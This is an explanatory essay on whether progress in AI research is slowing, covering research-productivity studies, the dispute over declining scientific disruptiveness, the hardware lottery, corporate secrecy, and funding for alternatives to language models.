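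As What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* explains, Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by a researcher's wage, which gives the number of people the money could have hired rather than a headcount. They found a similar pattern in American corn, where yields kept growing at about the same rate while research effort increased 6-fold, or more than 20-fold counting only work on breeding and engineering better plants.

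Some of that effort had other goals, such as making corn resist pests. But if research were as productive as ever, the share of effort aimed at higher yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%. What's New Under the Sun finds such a large shift implausible.

Another objection is to measuring research progress by percentage growth. If yields rise by 1.5 units a year, that is 1.5% growth when the yield is 100 and 1.0% when it is 150. An essay published by the OECD notes that, if research effort stayed constant, Bloom and colleagues would take the falling growth rate as a sign that ideas are getting harder to find, while others would say that the same effort still achieves the same improvement. What's New Under the Sun replies that researchers also get better computers and more knowledge to build on, so one might expect the same number of them to achieve larger improvements over time.

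In a 2020 master's thesis described in What's New Under the Sun, Tamay Besiroglu compared research effort with progress in machine learning. He measured effort by the number of different people publishing on a topic and progress by benchmark results, including 56 benchmarks in computer vision. Research effort in vision had grown about tenfold, but the pace of improvement had not increased, so each researcher was contributing less. He found the same for language and for machine learning on networks of connected data.

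His thesis appeared in the same year as GPT-3, so the success of large language models can't explain the decline he found. A more general cause is that researchers must learn more before they can contribute. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* finds decent evidence of this growing burden in AI papers, but notes that total progress need not slow if the field keeps adding resources.

Many more people now work on AI than in 2017, and models have improved faster since late 2024 than in the year after GPT-4. Bloom and colleagues argue that advances take increasing research effort, which doesn't imply that they have become less frequent. The advances of 2017 to 2020 may have taken relatively little effort partly because so few people had worked on very large language models.

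### Has science become less disruptive?

Lu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, which found that papers and patents had become less disruptive over several decades. By this measure, a paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on. Its score, called the CD index, is

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper being scored but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. If, over five years, six papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the older work, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1.

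A paper with no references always scores 1 if anyone cites it, because B and R are both zero. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that such papers produced the reported decline. A bug in plotting software left 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1 out of a chart in the original study, although the main analysis included them. Excluding scores of exactly 1 almost eliminated the decline for papers and made it much smaller for patents.

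Holst and colleagues couldn't see the references in the original data on papers, so they used a similar public database. In that database, 97% of the papers that scored 1 had no recorded references. They looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references, which the database had missed. As record-keeping improved, such errors became rarer, and the average score fell.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the public database was much worse than the one they had used. Theirs contained 48 of the 100 papers and had correctly recorded the references of 45. The critics' data also included 456 "For Dummies" guides and several children's books, which don't cite other work. After leaving out everything without references, Park and colleagues still found that papers' disruptiveness fell by an average of 15.5 percentile points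 between 1945 and 2010.

Percentiles can make a small change look large when most scores are close together. By Park and colleagues' figures, adding 0.082 to a typical paper's score moves it from the 50th to the 93rd percentile. But after applying the critics' correction to their original data, they found that the score itself fell by 0.082, so the use of percentiles can't be the whole explanation. The dispute over science in general remains open.

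The result matters less for AI because these comparisons end in 2010, two years before AlexNet. Park and colleagues mention several studies that found work in young or fast-changing fields, including AI, becoming more disruptive. This fits better with the rise in new ideas that Lu and colleagues found after each breakthrough than with their warning about exhaustion.

### The hardware lottery

Even if good ideas are as common as ever, some may fail because they don't suit the available computers. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe an idea winning because it fits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

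Neural networks made little progress for decades, although researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s. Ordinary processors were bad at the many simple multiplications that neural networks require, and AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to systems of logical rules. Progress sped up after researchers began training neural networks on graphics chips, which companies had developed for games and films. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

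The transformer benefited because its parallel training suited those chips, and chip designers then had good reason to favour it. Hooker reports that a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million, took two to three years to develop, and made economic sense only if it would be useful for more than three years. Companies therefore design chips for methods that already have many users.

This can make a better idea look worse. Suppose a new network needs half as many operations as a transformer but can use only a tenth as much of the chip's speed. It will take five times as long to train, and most researchers will reasonably give up on it. Hooker cites the real example of capsule networks, introduced in 2017 to help programs recognise objects from different angles. They ran fairly well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips designed for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests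 that text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in stages instead of writing it one token at a time, could have the same problem.

Nobody knows how much this has slowed progress. Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* adds that the lottery can speed up progress by directing effort towards methods that work on existing machines. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful and recommends that researchers develop methods for future hardware early, which would also help create a market for that hardware.

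Some old ideas have returned in a form that suits current chips, such as the LSTM-like memories in Kimi K3. An idea that loses the hardware lottery can therefore return later if someone finds a version that runs fast enough.

### Ideas that nobody publishes

Counts of papers also leave out anything that companies keep secret. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's size, architecture and training text in detail. Three years later, the company withheld all of this for GPT-4, along with the training method, citing competition and safety. A new technique inside GPT-4 would not appear in Lu and colleagues' data unless OpenAI's staff published it or someone else discovered it.

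Secrecy can make new ideas seem to be getting rarer when they aren't. If companies have 100 new ideas a year and go from publishing half of them to publishing a quarter, the number of published ideas falls from 50 to 25, even though researchers are as inventive as before.

Reasoning models show how such a gap can arise. After OpenAI released o1, other researchers had no detailed account of how to train such a model until DeepSeek described its own method a few months later. Companies probably have other unpublished methods, since they spend so much of their compute on research.

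However, this argument is easy to overuse, because nobody outside a company can count its secret ideas, and its unpublished work may be mostly small adjustments and failed experiments. Secrecy may also make new ideas rarer in the long run, because researchers can't combine methods they have never heard of, and several groups may spend months rediscovering the same thing.

### When does it make sense to converge?

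A field gains a lot by concentrating on a method that works. Researchers can share software, compare results and build directly on one another's improvements. If the many people who worked on large transformers had divided their time equally among ten architectures, the models built on all ten might have remained too small to be very useful.

Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient. They mention the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who thought scientists normally spend long periods working out the details of a shared approach. But they think a field also has to keep enough variety to build that approach's successor. For example, a minority of researchers kept working on neural networks for decades while most of the field preferred hand-written rules.

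Individual researchers have little reason to provide this variety. Suppose a team can gain one unit of progress from improving transformers, or try an alternative with a 1% chance of gaining 500. The alternative is worth five units on average, so the field would be better off if many teams tried it. But if rivals would copy a success and leave the team with a tenth of the benefit, the alternative is worth only half a unit to the team, so the team will sensibly stick with transformers.

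Conference rules may make this worse. Several large conferences now ask authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated a field of 100 scientists in which five submit about 20 papers per round and the rest submit about two. Those five make up 5% of the reviewer pool if everyone is equally available to review, but about 31% under a moderate version of the rule, before reviewers are matched to topics. Accepted papers then moved closer to the interests of those five scientists.

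The simulation's conclusion is partly built into its assumptions. The model measures a paper's quality by how close it is to its author's expertise, but the simulated reviewers penalise a paper 7.5 times as heavily for departing from their own tastes as for straying from that expertise. Lu and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration, not a prediction. They recommend giving the most prolific authors less power over publication and rewarding work outside the dominant approach.

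### Money for alternatives

Investors already fund some of this variety. The publication Transformer describes researchers who doubt that scaling is enough as "betting billions" in the headline of its article on them.

One of the best-known bets is AMI Labs, a start-up Yann LeCun launched after leaving Meta. It works on world models, which learn to predict how actions change the world. LeCun's JEPA approach predicts a compressed description instead of every detail. If a video shows a kettle falling off a table, a model that predicts pixels has to guess where each drop of water will land. A JEPA model could ignore the drops and predict only that the kettle will end up on the floor, surrounded by water. The publication Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, a version developed at Meta, could move objects it had never seen before.

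Other start-ups are betting on systems that learn by trial and error, using little or no human-written text. They hope to build systems that learn from much less experience. A learner driver may need about 50 hours of practice, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars have travelled more than 200 million miles, plus billions more in simulation. At least one start-up has not disclosed what it is working on.

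Large AI companies fund such work too. Google DeepMind announced plans at the start of 2025 to build very large models that simulate the world. Developers already use world models to generate realistic images and train self-driving cars.

Some alternatives to large language models still use the transformer, though. V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers and differs from a language model mainly in what it learns to predict. Some of the money therefore supports new ways of training transformers rather than attempts to replace them.
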